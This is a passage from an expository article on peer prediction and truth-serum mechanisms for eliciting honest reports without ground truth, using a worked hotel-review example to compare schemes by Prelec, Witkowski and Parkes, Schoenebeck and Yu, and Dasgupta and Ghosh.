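However, dividing by the forecast can make lying pay much more than honesty. If Bob would recommend the hotel, he gives only a 0.35 chance to a "yes" from Alice, because he knows how strict she is. If he wouldn't, he gives a 0.90 chance to a "no". A match on "yes" therefore pays Alice 2.86 euros and a match on "no" pays 1.11. When she wouldn't recommend the hotel, honesty earns her 0.257 × 1.11 = 0.29 euros and saying "yes" earns 0.743 × 2.86 = 2.12. When Bob would recommend it, honesty earns him 0.38 euros and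 saying "no" earns 2.53.

The scheme divides by Bob's forecast of Alice because, when the two people are alike, that forecast equals Alice's forecast of Bob after the same signal. Here the two forecasts after a "yes" differ, at 0.35 and 0.933.

The one number the designer is missing is the probability, before anyone has observed anything, that Alice will say "yes". If she knew it was 30%, she could pay Alice Bob's forecast minus 0.30 for a "yes" and 0.30 minus his forecast for a "no". Bob's forecast averages 0.333 when Alice would recommend the hotel and 0.286 when she wouldn't, so honesty would pay better in both cases. Knowing how often Bob says "yes" would also work, because the designer could then weight matches by the frequency of his answers.

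The designer could get this number by asking for forecasts before the stay or by looking at the answers to many similar questions. If she has only one question and can ask it only after the stay, she can ask more people.

### A crowd, or three people who are alike

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced, is the original scheme for a designer who doesn't know the prior. Everyone in a large group gives an answer and forecasts how the group will answer. An answer earns

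ln (share of people who gave it / average forecast of that share),

where the average is a geometric mean. The payment is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted, whether or not it is the majority answer. Forecasts earn a separate score for accuracy.

This encourages honesty because each person treats her own experience as evidence about everyone else. In a large crowd of guests at the hotel with the 0.7 prior, if the hotel is good, 80% say "good" while the average forecast for "good" is about 65%. If it is bad, 90% say "bad" while the average forecast for "bad" is about 60%. A guest who had a bad stay thinks the hotel is probably bad, so she expects "bad" to be the answer that people underestimated. Her expected score is 0.145 if she says "bad" and −0.786 if she says "good". After a good stay, it is 0.131 if she says "good" and −0.330 if she says "bad".

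A small group can't provide a reliable share. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, use the hotel's numbers to show what happens with three people. The version for finite groups leaves out the person being scored and one other, so the "crowd" is a single report, which the formula smooths to a share of 1/3 or 2/3. The share of "good" answers never exceeds 0.667, but anyone who had a good stay forecasts 0.764, so "good" looks overpredicted even when everyone says it. After a good stay, an honest report earns −0.450 on average, and saying "bad" earns 0.298. A large enough group solves the problem, but the size needed depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know.

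Witkowski and Parkes make the method work for questions with two answers and groups of three or more. To score Alice under their *robust Bayesian truth serum*, the designer takes Bob's forecast and raises it if Alice says "good" or lowers it if she says "bad". The size of the change is the forecast's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The designer then scores the adjusted forecast against Carol's report under the quadratic rule.

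Suppose Bob had a good stay and forecasts 0.764. The adjusted forecast is 1.000 if Alice says "good" and 0.529 if she says "bad". If Alice knew Bob's stay was good, she would put the chance that Carol had a good stay at 0.795 after a good stay of her own and 0.664 after a bad one. Of the two adjusted forecasts, 1.000 is nearer to 0.795 and 0.529 is nearer to 0.664. The quadratic rule pays more for the nearer forecast, so Alice expects to earn more by being honest. The same is true if Bob had a bad stay. Averaging over both cases, Alice expects 0.79 from honesty and 0.66 from lying after a good stay, and 0.80 from honesty and 0.62 from lying after a bad one.

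The designer needs Carol because Bob's forecast is about other people's stays. The designer can't test it on Bob's own report, and if she tested it on Alice's, Alice could choose the outcome.

Two guests would have been enough for the scheme that divides by the forecast, because these guests are alike. Adding a third makes it possible to limit the payments. The robust serum pays each person between 0 and 2, so the designer knows her largest possible bill and nobody can end up owing money. Under the original serum, a person who forecasts 0% or 100% can lose an unlimited amount. The robust serum does not help with the strict and lenient guests, because its proof also needs people to be alike.

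### A source, a target and an expert

Zhang and Chen's *knowledge-free* mechanism handles people who differ from one another by letting someone who knows Alice interpret her report. Everyone first reports a signal. Bob then sees Alice's report and forecasts Carol's. The designer scores this forecast against Carol's report and pays the score to both Bob and Alice. Everyone takes a turn in each position.

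Bob wants to forecast well, so Alice wants him to have accurate information. At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, suppose both had good stays. Bob's forecast for Carol is 0.795 if Alice reports her stay honestly and 0.664 if she lies. After a good stay, Alice's expected score under the logarithmic rule, averaged over what Bob may have observed, is −0.538 if she is honest and −0.710 if she lies. If Alice is strict, Bob allows for that when he reads her report, so the designer doesn't have to.

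The mechanism requires what Zhang and Chen call *second-order stochastic relevance*, a condition slightly stronger than stochastic relevance. For any two signals Alice might have, there must be at least one signal Bob could have that would make his forecast of Carol depend on which of the two he learns Alice has. Zhang and Chen also describe a version without a second round, in which Bob gives a separate forecast for each report Alice might make.

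Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, give the three positions names. The *target* reports a signal, the *expert* forecasts that report, and the *source* reports a signal that may help the expert. The expert forecasts twice, once before seeing the source's report and once after. With logarithmic scores, the payments are:

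| Role | Payment |
|---|---|
| Expert | score of the initial forecast + score of the improved forecast |
| Source | score of the improved forecast − 3 × score of the initial forecast |
| Target | 0 |

The source can't affect the initial forecast, so subtracting three times that forecast's score doesn't change her incentives, but it makes the total exactly twice the improvement in the expert's score. If anyone hides or blurs information, the expected improvement shrinks. Honesty therefore gives the group more than any other set of strategies except relabelling, which no scheme without the prior can make strictly worse. A random draw decides which reporter is the source and which is the target, so both have a reason to be honest. Another version pays the target instead, using a difference of logarithmic scores.

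The expert doesn't need to have observed anything. Suppose Carol has never stayed at the hotel but knows how Alice and Bob judge hotels. She starts with a 0.80 chance that Bob will say "yes", then raises it to 0.933 if Alice says "yes" or lowers it to 0.743 if Alice says "no". When Alice wouldn't recommend the hotel, Carol's updated forecast scores −0.570 on average if Alice is honest and −0.748 if she lies. When Alice would recommend it, the forecast scores −0.245 if she is honest and −0.368 if she lies. If Bob is the source instead, Carol forecasts a 0.35 chance that Alice will say "yes" after a "yes" from Bob and 0.10 after a "no", and honesty is again best for him. In effect, Carol applies the Miller method with her own copy of the table.

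Carol's first forecast of Alice, before she hears from Bob, is 0.30, which is the number the designer was missing. But if Carol misjudges the two guests, the scheme fails in the same way as it does when a designer relies on a wrong table of her own. The incentives may also be weak. With this pair, Alice's report improves Carol's score by only 0.028 on average.

Schoenebeck and Yu also offer a way to avoid two rounds. The designer randomly picks a possible report from the source, or no report, and asks the expert to forecast as if that were what the source had said. The forecast counts only if the expert saw no report or if the report she saw matches the source's actual one. They also suggest that a learning algorithm could act as the expert, which would suit a designer with only two human reporters and plenty of past data. They warn that an algorithm trained on all films would mislead if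 two reviewers agree about dramas but always disagree about comedies. The algorithm would have to take the film itself into account.

### Whether two unlike people can be enough

These results show that three people are enough, but none of the papers above proves that two unlike people who give forecasts at a single time are too few. Schoenebeck and Yu say that their own mechanisms need three people, and that a later scheme of Prelec's needs only two because it asks for forecasts before and after the observation. Zhang and Chen leave open whether a designer who does not know the prior can get honest signals whenever stochastic relevance holds.

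If each person gives only one answer and one forecast, a short argument settles the matter. Compare the strict and lenient guests with a second pair:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| How often Alice would say "yes" | 0.300 | 0.213 |
| How often Bob would say "yes" | 0.800 | 0.452 |
| Alice's forecast of a "yes" from Bob, if hers is "yes" | 0.933 | **0.743** |
| Alice's forecast of a "yes" from Bob, if hers is "no" | **0.743** | 0.373 |
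| Bob's forecast of a "yes" from Alice, if his is "yes" | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Bob's forecast of a "yes" from Alice, if his is "no" | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In the first pair, an Alice who would *not* recommend the hotel believes that with probability 0.743 an honest Bob will say "yes" and forecast 0.35, and that otherwise he will say "no" and forecast 0.10. In the second pair, an Alice who *would* recommend it believes the same. Any payment rule based only on the two answers and the two forecasts therefore gives both Alices the same expected payment for the same report. If saying "no" and forecasting 0.743 is best for the first Alice, it is also best for the second, who would be lying. So no such rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium for both pairs.

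Both Alices expect Bob's forecast to average 0.286. This is low for someone who says "yes" 30% of the time and high for someone who says it 21% of the time, and the designer cannot tell from the reports which of them it is.

The argument doesn't apply if the designer asks for more information. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, mention the bluntest option, which is to ask everyone for the entire prior and heavily penalise anyone whose version differs from the others'. This works in theory with two people, because both know the same prior. But they expect that in practice most people's answers would differ, so the designer would have to penalise nearly everyone.

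A gentler option is to ask each guest to predict the other's forecasts. Bob states what Alice would forecast about his answer if she would recommend the hotel, and what she would forecast if she wouldn't. The honest figures are 0.933 and 0.743. Alice makes her own forecast, and the designer pays her for it with a proper scoring rule. The designer pays Bob according to how close the figure that matches Alice's answer comes to her forecast. The designer then uses Bob's two figures to translate Alice's answer into a forecast and scores it against Bob's answer, as in the Miller method. If Alice wouldn't recommend the hotel, an honest answer is translated into 0.743, which is her real belief, and a lie into 0.933. The designer does the same for Bob with the roles reversed.

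Honesty is then a strict equilibrium for two unlike people at a single time, and the designer needs no table. But Bob has to know how strict Alice is, know that she knows how lenient he is, and work out what she would predict in each case. The reward for getting this right may also be small. Under the quadratic rule, if Alice falsely says "yes", she loses only (0.933 − 0.743)² = 0.036 euros on average. If the designer can find somebody who knows both guests' habits, it is simpler to ask that person for two ordinary forecasts.

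## Asking for a forecast before and after the observation

In the example of the strict and lenient guests, the designer lacked one number, the probability that Alice says "yes" as judged before anyone has observed anything. Once Bob has stayed at the hotel, his forecast of her answer combines that probability with what he saw, so the designer has to ask him before his stay. Witkowski and Parkes use the term *temporal separation* for settings where the designer can make each person submit one report before observing and another afterwards. A travel site can ask at booking and again after the stay. A conference can ask reviewers for an opinion on the title and abstract, and again once they have the full paper. A crowdsourcing platform can ask a worker before it shows her the task.

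A single forecast after the stay is ambiguous. Alice may give Bob about a 34% chance of a good stay either because she had a bad stay at a hotel that had a 70% chance of being good, or because she had a good stay at one that had only a 6% chance. Miller and colleagues suggested asking each person for her signal and all her prior beliefs. Witkowski and Parkes point out that this fails if she reports everything at once, because both explanations imply the same forecast and so earn the same payment. Asking for her beliefs before the stay would solve this, but she would have to state three probabilities if there are two kinds of hotel and five if there are three. It is enough to ask her for one forecast before the stay, in addition to the one after it.

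### Two forecasts and the direction of change

Witkowski and Parkes's basic mechanism has four steps:

1. Before the stay, each guest forecasts the probability that the other will have a good one.
2. Each guest stays at the hotel.
3. Each guest makes the same forecast again.
4. The designer reads a rise as "good" and a fall as "bad". She scores both of Alice's forecasts against the answer she inferred for Bob, using a strictly proper scoring rule, and does the same for Bob.

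Suppose Alice forecasts 0.59 at booking and 0.339 after a bad stay. Under the quadratic rule she earns 1.40 euros if Bob's forecast rose and 1.54 if it fell. (The worked example in the paper gives 1.54 for the first case, but that is the payment for the second.)

Alice's forecasts determine what the designer infers about her stay, but that inference affects only Bob's payment. Alice therefore faces two ordinary forecasting problems, and honesty is her best strategy in both if Bob is honest.

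The guests don't need to share a prior. This matters because *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that respondents in public datasets often have very different priors. Alice only has to think that there are at least two kinds of hotel, that guests enjoy some kinds more often than others, and that no kind guarantees a good or a bad stay. A good stay then always raises her forecast, and a bad one lowers it. The same is true for Bob, so his honest forecasts reveal whether his stay was good whatever his prior is, and Alice doesn't need to know that prior.

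The formal model assumes that each guest thinks the other judges hotels the same way. However, the designer uses only the direction in which a forecast changes, and this is also right for the strict and lenient guests. Alice's forecast of a "yes" from Bob starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.933 or falls to 0.743, while Bob's forecast of a "yes" from Alice starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.35 or falls to 0.10.

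The mechanism works only for yes-or-no questions. With three possible answers, some probabilities would rise and others fall, and the designer couldn't always tell which signal caused the change. Witkowski and Parkes leave open whether the mechanism can be extended, and note that people would then have to forecast a probability for each answer.

A more practical weakness is that the inferred answer depends on the sign of a change that may be tiny. An inattentive guest can move her forecast by one percentage point at random. This costs her 0.0001 euros under the quadratic rule, and the designer still records a definite answer. Rounding can also hide real changes. Witkowski and Parkes suggest a scale from 0 to 10 in place of probabilities, but Bob started at 3, and his 0.35 after a "yes" is halfway between 3 and 4, so it could be rounded back to 3. When a person's two forecasts are equal, they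 suggest paying him as usual but not using him to score anyone else. If there are only two guests and Bob's forecasts are equal, they propose scoring Alice against a random signal.

### One forecast, then the answer

The second design, the *shadow* mechanism, asks for a forecast before the stay and only "good" or "bad" afterwards. The designer works out a second forecast from the two. In the compact version, if Alice's first forecast is *y*, the second is

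(1 − 2δ)*y* + 2δ if she says "good", and (1 − 2δ)*y* if she says "bad".

The designer scores this constructed forecast against Bob's answer under the quadratic rule. She chooses δ in advance, and the two possible forecasts are 2δ apart. With δ = 0.2 and *y* = 0.59, they are 0.754 and 0.354, close to Alice's real beliefs of 0.764 and 0.339. After a bad stay, Alice expects 0.78 euros if she reports honestly and 0.60 if she lies. After a good stay, she expects 0.82 and 0.65.

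The formula above accounts for good stays being more common than bad ones, so Alice can state her actual belief, 0.59, as her first forecast. A simpler rule would add δ to the first forecast for "good" and subtract it for "bad", giving 0.79 and 0.39. Because good stays are more common, these would average 0.626, which is more than Alice believes, and she would compensate by lowering her first forecast to 0.554.

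The designer must also know a minimum for how much a stay changes a guest's mind. Let *p* be Alice's honest first forecast and *g* the gap between her beliefs after a good and a bad stay. If she is honest, the constructed forecasts differ from her real beliefs, which costs her on average

*p*(1 − *p*)(2δ − *g*)².

She could instead always say "good" and choose her first forecast so that the constructed one equals *p*. That costs her *p*(1 − *p*)*g*². Honesty is therefore better only if δ is less than *g*, and this must hold for every guest.

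At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, *g* is 0.425, so a δ of 0.2 is safe. But a guest who thinks hotels hardly differ might have a *g* of only 0.1. With δ = 0.2, she would expect to earn more by forecasting 0.317 at booking and then saying "good" whatever happened. A very small δ avoids this but weakens the incentive to tell the truth. With δ = 0.01, lying after a bad stay costs Alice 1 cent, compared with 17 cents when δ is 0.2.

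The correction also relies on Alice expecting to say "good" as often as Bob does. This isn't true of the strict guest, who says "yes" 30% of the time while Bob does so 80% of the time. With δ = 0.1, her best plan is to forecast 0.925 at booking instead of 0.80 and answer honestly after the stay. If she does forecast 0.80, a "yes" is converted to a forecast of 0.84 and a "no" to 0.64. When she wouldn't recommend the hotel, her true belief that Bob will say "yes" is 0.743, which is slightly nearer to 0.84, so she should lie and say "yes".

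### Paying Alice when Bob's forecast moves towards her answer

Another way to use the early forecast is to pay Alice according to how Bob's forecasts of *her* change. Each guest forecasts the other's answer before the stay. Afterwards, each gives an answer of their own and a new forecast. Alice's answer then earns

ln(Bob's later forecast of her answer) − ln(Bob's earlier forecast of it).

She gains if Bob's stay made her answer seem more likely to him and loses if the stay made it seem less likely. Bob's forecasts earn him a separate payment under a proper scoring rule. The two guests also swap roles.

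It isn't obvious that this rewards honesty, because a proper scoring rule normally rewards the person who makes the forecast, and here it pays the person whose answer is the outcome. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step. Suppose Alice reports *x* and Bob's signal was *b*. His later forecast of *x* is P(*x* | *b*) and his earlier one was P(*x*). Their ratio is

P(*x* | *b*) / P(*x*) = P(*x*, *b*) / (P(*x*) P(*b*)) = P(*b* | *x*) / P(*b*).

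Alice's payment is therefore

ln P(*b* | *x*) − ln P(*b*).

Alice's report doesn't affect the second term. The first term is the logarithmic score of the forecast that someone who had observed *x* would make about Bob's signal. If Alice observed *x*, that forecast is her own belief, so honesty gives her the highest expected payment. This is the Miller method under the logarithmic rule, with the payment shifted by an amount Alice can't influence. The designer doesn't need the table because Bob's two forecasts replace it.

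At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, Alice's payments are:

| | Bob's stay was good | Bob's stay was bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice says "good"** | 0.259 | −0.554 |
| **Alice says "bad"** | −0.554 | 0.478 |

After a bad stay, she expects 0.128 from honesty and −0.278 from lying. After a good stay, she expects 0.067 from honesty and −0.311 from lying. If she is honest, her average over both kinds of stay is 0.092. This is the *mutual information* of the two signals, which measures how much one reveals about the other, in units called nats. If Bob is honest, an answer that doesn't depend on her stay cannot earn a positive amount on average.

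The payment also works for the strict and lenient guests. Bob's first forecast of a "yes" from Alice supplies the missing 0.30. When Alice wouldn't recommend the hotel, an honest "no" earns ln(0.65 / 0.70) = −0.074 if Bob would recommend it and ln(0.90 / 0.70) = 0.251 if he wouldn't. She expects 0.010 from honesty and −0.168 from saying "yes". When she would recommend it, she expects 0.071 from honesty and −0.052 from lying. Honesty is also best for Bob. When he would recommend the hotel, he expects 0.006 from saying so and −0.221 from denying it.

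This payment allows any number of possible answers, and Bob's signals need not match Alice's. But unlike the basic mechanism, it requires Alice and Bob to have at least roughly the same prior, because it uses Bob's forecasts in place of Alice's own view of how their stays are related. Suppose Bob's prior probability that the hotel is good is 0.7 and Alice's is 0.9. After a bad stay, Alice thinks Bob's stay was good with probability 0.567. If she knows how Bob forecasts, she expects a payment of −0.107 for reporting honestly and −0.093 for saying "good", so she lies.

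The logarithmic rule is also essential when there are three or more answers. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with three signals in which, under the quadratic rule, an honest agent earns 0.0878 on average, while one who reports the first signal as the second earns 0.0990. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob's signal adds as much to a forecast of Alice's signal as hers adds to a forecast of his, but the quadratic rule lacks this symmetry.

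With only two answers, the designer doesn't need the logarithm. She can use the simpler payment that relied on knowing Alice's 30%, replacing that figure with Bob's earlier forecast. Alice then earns Bob's later forecast of her answer minus his earlier one. At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, this payment averages +0.107 if she reports a bad stay honestly and −0.107 if she lies about it. It is always between −1 and 1. It also still works under the disagreement just described, because its threshold is 0.59 rather than 0.559.

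### From the information pump to the bilateral truth serum

The idea of paying the person whose answer somebody else forecasts is older than the Miller method. Schoenebeck and Yu trace it to Drazen Prelec's unpublished working paper *A two-person scoring rule for subjective reports* (2001), which studies games called *information pumps*. These games reward truthful reports with improvements in logarithmic forecast scores. Product designers took an early interest, and Dahan and Hauser's *The virtual customer* includes the information pump among six web-based ways of learning what customers want.

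Schoenebeck and Yu make a weaker assumption than Prelec. His proof requires that, whatever the forecaster has observed, any two signals the person being forecast might have lead to different probabilities for *every* signal the other informant might have. Suppose Alice is the person being forecast, and she rates the hotel from one to three stars. If two of her possible ratings made a one-star rating from the other informant equally likely, the proof would not apply, even if they led to very different probabilities for two and three stars. Schoenebeck and Yu require only Zhang and Chen's second-order stochastic relevance, so a difference in the other probabilities is enough.

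Prelec's later scheme for two people, *Bilateral Bayesian truth serum* (2021), combines the logarithmic payment with Witkowski and Parkes's before-and-after timing. The forecaster's own observation takes the place of a third person's report. Schoenebeck and Yu say Prelec developed it independently of their work. His laboratory at MIT listed the paper as work in progress.

*“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists the usual assumptions of these schemes. People update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and care only about their score. They also share a prior that is common knowledge, or at least each signal leads to a different belief about other people's signals. The analyst needs to know only the list of possible signals, each of which corresponds to one answer. The weaker condition on beliefs isn't enough for the two-person payment above. In the example with priors of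 0.7 and 0.9, Alice still lies even though each guest's stay changes that guest's beliefs.

### What the extra forecast costs

The designer has to reach each person twice, and the first contact must come before the observation. A booking site can do this easily, but a review site that first contacts guests after they check out can't. Some people will also make the first forecast and never return, and with only two guests, the designer can't score one if the other drops out.

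People also have to make forecasts. For a hotel, Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking how likely another customer is to recommend it to a friend, which seems manageable. Explaining the payment may not make the forecasts more truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) studied the effect of telling people about the incentives in *Belief Elicitation*, whose subtitle describes the result as "limiting truth telling". Cautious people may also move their forecasts towards 0.5, where the quadratic rule pays the same whatever happens. The basic mechanism still works if a guest shades both forecasts in the same way, because the direction of change stays the same.

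The logarithmic payment has no upper or lower limit, and Alice's depends on forecasts that Bob chooses. If his later forecast of "good" is 1% and she says "good", she loses 4.08. If his earlier forecast was close to zero, she can win a very large amount. If the designer scores Bob's forecasts by the quadratic rule, he and Alice can therefore gain by colluding, as they can when the payment for a match is divided by the forecast. Scoring his forecasts by the logarithmic rule at the same scale removes the joint gain, because Bob loses exactly what his bad first forecast adds to Alice's payment. The designer can also treat forecasts below 5% as 5% and those above 95% as 95%, which keeps Alice's payment between -2.94 and 2.94. This changes nothing for honest guests in either example.

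Paying for forecasts creates another problem, because predictable answers are easy to forecast. If both guests always say "good" and forecast it with certainty, each earns 0 under the logarithmic rule. Honest guests average −1.17, because they lose 1.26 on their forecasts and earn only 0.09 on their answers. Schoenebeck and Yu correct for this by adjusting a third person's payment, but here there are only two people. The designer can instead give the forecasts a small weight. At 5% of full weight, honest guests average +0.03, but the reward for careful forecasting is also twenty times smaller.

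Bob must make his first forecast before his stay begins. If he makes it after the stay, it will equal his second, and Alice will earn nothing whatever she reports. A first forecast made partway through the stay can mislead the designer. Suppose a guest sees a filthy lobby at check-in and then makes her first forecast, 0.25. The rest of the stay is poor but not as bad as she feared, and her second forecast is 0.339. Under the basic mechanism, the designer would record a good stay because her forecast rose.

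Having information before the observation is not a problem in itself. If reviewers forecast after reading an abstract, the logarithmic payment rewards them for what the full paper adds. But, as in the Miller method, Alice's answer must stay secret until Bob has made both forecasts. If he sees it before his second forecast, he can predict it with near certainty. Alice then earns about 0.53 for "good" and 0.89 for "bad", so she says "bad" whatever her stay was like.

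For some questions, the designer does not need to ask for a forecast before the observation. Witkowski and Parkes give the example of a worker who sees two sets of tags for an image and says which is better. Before seeing them, the worker has no reason to favour either, so the designer can assume a first forecast of 0.5 and ask only for the answer.

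## Many similar questions: paying for agreement beyond chance

Suppose a travel site sends Alice and Bob to a list of hotels. The site doesn't know the joint table and asks for no forecasts, only "good" or "bad" for each hotel. The list lets the site estimate how often the two guests would give the same answer by luck, which it couldn't do with a single hotel. Alice's report on one hotel and Bob's report on another can match only by luck, so the site can count these matches and subtract them from the matches on the same hotel.

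Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed the first scheme that pays for agreement beyond chance, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. They had in mind workers who check images for adult content and students who grade each other's homework. Workers and students can both approve everything without looking, and two people who do so always agree.

### Subtracting the lucky matches

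For a list of at least three hotels, the scheme works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob stay at every hotel and report "good" or "bad" for each.
2. The designer picks one hotel as the *bonus* hotel and credits both guests with 1 euro if their reports about it match.
3. She takes Alice's report about a second hotel and Bob's report about a third, and deducts 1 euro from both guests if these match.
4. She repeats this with each hotel as the bonus hotel, using every report equally often for credits and deductions.

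If 70% of the hotels are good, two honest guests' reports match with probability 0.722 when they review the same hotel and 0.59² + 0.41² = 0.516 when they review different hotels. Each guest therefore earns 0.722 − 0.516 = 0.206 euros per hotel on average. Two guests who always say "good" gain 1 euro and lose 1 euro every time, so they earn nothing. A guest who reports by tossing a coin also earns nothing on average, whatever the other guest does.

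The guests must not know which hotel is the bonus hotel. If they did, they would face plain matching there, with all its faults.

The designer can reduce the role of chance by using every possible pair of reports, as Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, do for two hospitals that sell labels for medical images. Take four hotels:

| | Hotel 1 | Hotel 2 | Hotel 3 | Hotel 4 |
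|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | good | good | bad | good |
| **Bob** | good | bad | bad | good |

The reports match on three of the four hotels, a rate of 0.75. Alice's report about one hotel can be paired with Bob's report about another in 12 ways, and 5 of these pairs match, a rate of 0.417. Each guest earns 0.75 − 0.417 = 0.333 euros per hotel. The payment can be negative on an unlucky list. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each payment, which prevents negative payments because the deduction is never more than 1.

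After a bad stay, Alice expects Bob to say "bad" about the same hotel with probability 0.661 and about a different one with probability 0.41. An honest report therefore earns her 0.251 euros on average, and a lie loses her the same amount. After a good stay, she earns 0.174 by being honest and loses as much by lying. She should say "good" whenever she thinks Bob is more likely to say it about this hotel than about another. The threshold is P(good), as it was when the designer weighted matches by frequency, but the designer no longer needs to know that number. If 90% of the hotels are good, the case in which plain matching rewarded lying, an honest report of a bad stay earns 0.433 − 0.27 = 0.163 and a lie loses the same amount.

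The scheme also works for the strict and lenient guests, for whom every rule based on one answer and one forecast each failed. When Alice wouldn't recommend a hotel, an honest "no" earns her 0.257 − 0.20 = 0.057 euros and a "yes" loses her 0.057. When Bob would recommend it, an honest "yes" earns him 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 euros. If both answer honestly, each guest earns an average of 0.08 euros per hotel.

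### Twice the determinant

For yes-or-no answers, the expected payment has a simple formula. Write the joint table of the two guests' reports as

| | Bob: "good" | Bob: "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: "good"** | *a* | *b* |
| **Alice: "bad"** | *c* | *d* |

Matches on "good" exceed the lucky ones by *a* − (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*). Because the four entries add up to 1, this equals *ad* − *bc*, the *determinant* of the table. Matches on "bad" exceed the lucky ones by the same amount. The expected payment is therefore

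2(*ad* − *bc*),

which for honest guests is 2 × (0.451 × 0.271 − 0.139²) = 0.206. Dasgupta and Ghosh reach an equivalent expression in the course of their proof.

The formula also shows what any other strategy earns. Define a guest's *gap* as the probability that she says "good" after a good stay minus the probability that she says it after a bad one. Garbling multiplies the determinant by the gap of each guest, so the payment is

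0.206 × Alice's gap × Bob's gap.

An honest guest has a gap of 1, an uninformative guest has a gap of 0, and a guest who relabels has a gap of −1. If Alice reports half of her bad stays as "good", her gap is 0.5 and both guests earn half what they would if she were honest. No pair of strategies earns more than joint honesty, and only joint relabelling earns as much. The scheme is therefore strongly truthful for yes-or-no questions with positive correlation. It isn't dominantly truthful, because an honest Alice loses 0.206 per hotel if Bob relabels. Squaring the determinant would remove the dependence on its sign, and a later payment rule uses this idea.

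The honest payment also depends on the choice of hotels. With the same guests, it is 0.98 times the share of good hotels times the share of bad ones, so it falls from 0.206 when 70% of the hotels are good to 0.088 at 90% and 0.010 at 99%. A designer can strengthen the incentives by choosing a more even mix of good and bad hotels.

### What the list and the guests must be like

The scheme needs the questions to look alike beforehand, meaning that the same joint table applies to each. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), which applies the approach to training machine-learning models jointly, states this requirement as a rule that participants "cannot distinguish tasks before seeing their signals".

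Suppose instead that half the list consists of beach resorts, 90% of them good, and half of roadside motels, 10% of them good. Alice has a bad stay at a resort. She puts the chance that Bob will call it "good" at 0.567, but he says "good" about only 45% of the whole list, so she expects to earn 0.117 by saying "good" and lose 0.117 by honestly saying "bad". Two guests could also skip their stays, call every resort good and every motel bad, and earn 0.50 per hotel, compared with 0.245 if both are honest. Comparing resorts only with resorts and motels only with motels fixes both problems here. Honesty after a bad resort stay then earns 0.163, and reporting by hotel type earns nothing. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) covers the general problem, in which each question has its own joint table.

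The questions must also be independent. If all the hotels belong to one chain whose standards neither guest knows, a good stay at one makes a good stay at another more likely. Honest guests then match more often on different hotels, so the deduction takes away part of what they earned.

In return, the guests don't need a common prior. Kong points out that Alice and Bob may believe in different joint tables, and that neither table has to be symmetric between them, as long as both think the questions are alike. For the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme, each must also believe that their signals are positively correlated.

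The last assumption is that each guest applies the same rule to every question. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to report "good, bad, good, bad" for a list of four hotels. They match on every hotel, but on only a third of the pairs of different hotels, so each earns 0.667 per hotel without visiting any of them. The designer can prevent this by showing each guest the list in a separate random order. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* proves that a guest who changes her rule from question to question then earns the same on average as if she had applied the average of her rules to every question. The average of the alternating rules is a coin toss, which earns nothing. Shuffling doesn't help if the guests can recognise the hotels, because they could alternate in alphabetical order instead.

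A guest may also look at all her stays before reporting any of them. A student grading a pile of essays, for example, might avoid failing everybody. If the answers are yes-or-no and Bob is honest, this gives Alice no reason to lie, because where she had a good stay, the chance that Bob says "good" is at least as high as its average over the other hotels, and where she had a bad stay, it is at most as high. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, finds that under the payment based on the squared determinant, honesty is likewise a best reply to anyone who applies the same rule to every question. But two people who both report a fixed pattern can earn more than two honest people. Much of the theory still leaves such strategies out. Aznag and colleagues fix each agent's rule across questions, and so does *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing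 Inequality* (2026).

### Opposite tastes and finer grades

If Alice likes lively hotels and Bob likes quiet ones, their signals are negatively correlated. Suppose their joint table is the usual one with Bob's two columns swapped. Their honest reports then match on 27.8% of hotels, compared with the 48.4% expected by chance, so each loses 0.206 per hotel. Alice could turn this into a gain of 0.206 by reporting the opposite of her signal, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

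More than two answers cause a subtler problem. Suppose guests can describe a stay as poor, fair or great. Each cell below gives the joint probability of a pair of signals, minus the probability of that pair if the two stays had nothing to do with each other:

| | Bob: poor | Bob: fair | Bob: great |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: poor** | 0.28 − 0.16 = +0.12 | 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06 | 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06 |
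| **Alice: fair** | 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06 | 0.13 − 0.09 = +0.04 | 0.11 − 0.09 = +0.02 |
| **Alice: great** | 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06 | 0.11 − 0.09 = +0.02 | 0.13 − 0.09 = +0.04 |

These differences form the *Delta matrix*. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme, honest guests earn the sum of its diagonal, 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.20. If both call their great stays "fair", they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.24. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because if Bob is honest, Alice expects 0.133 for reporting a great stay truthfully and 0.067 for calling it "fair". But honesty no longer pays the most, and the designer could become unable to tell fair stays from great ones.

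*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme is strongly truthful if every signal makes all the other signals less likely for the peer. When the table is symmetric and the Delta matrix has no zero entries, this condition is also necessary. It is reasonable for a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks. It is less reasonable for grades, because a grader who gives an essay 1 out of 5 may expect a colleague to give it a 1 or a 2. The paper tests the condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five. These results assume that the students graded honestly.

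### Correlated Agreement

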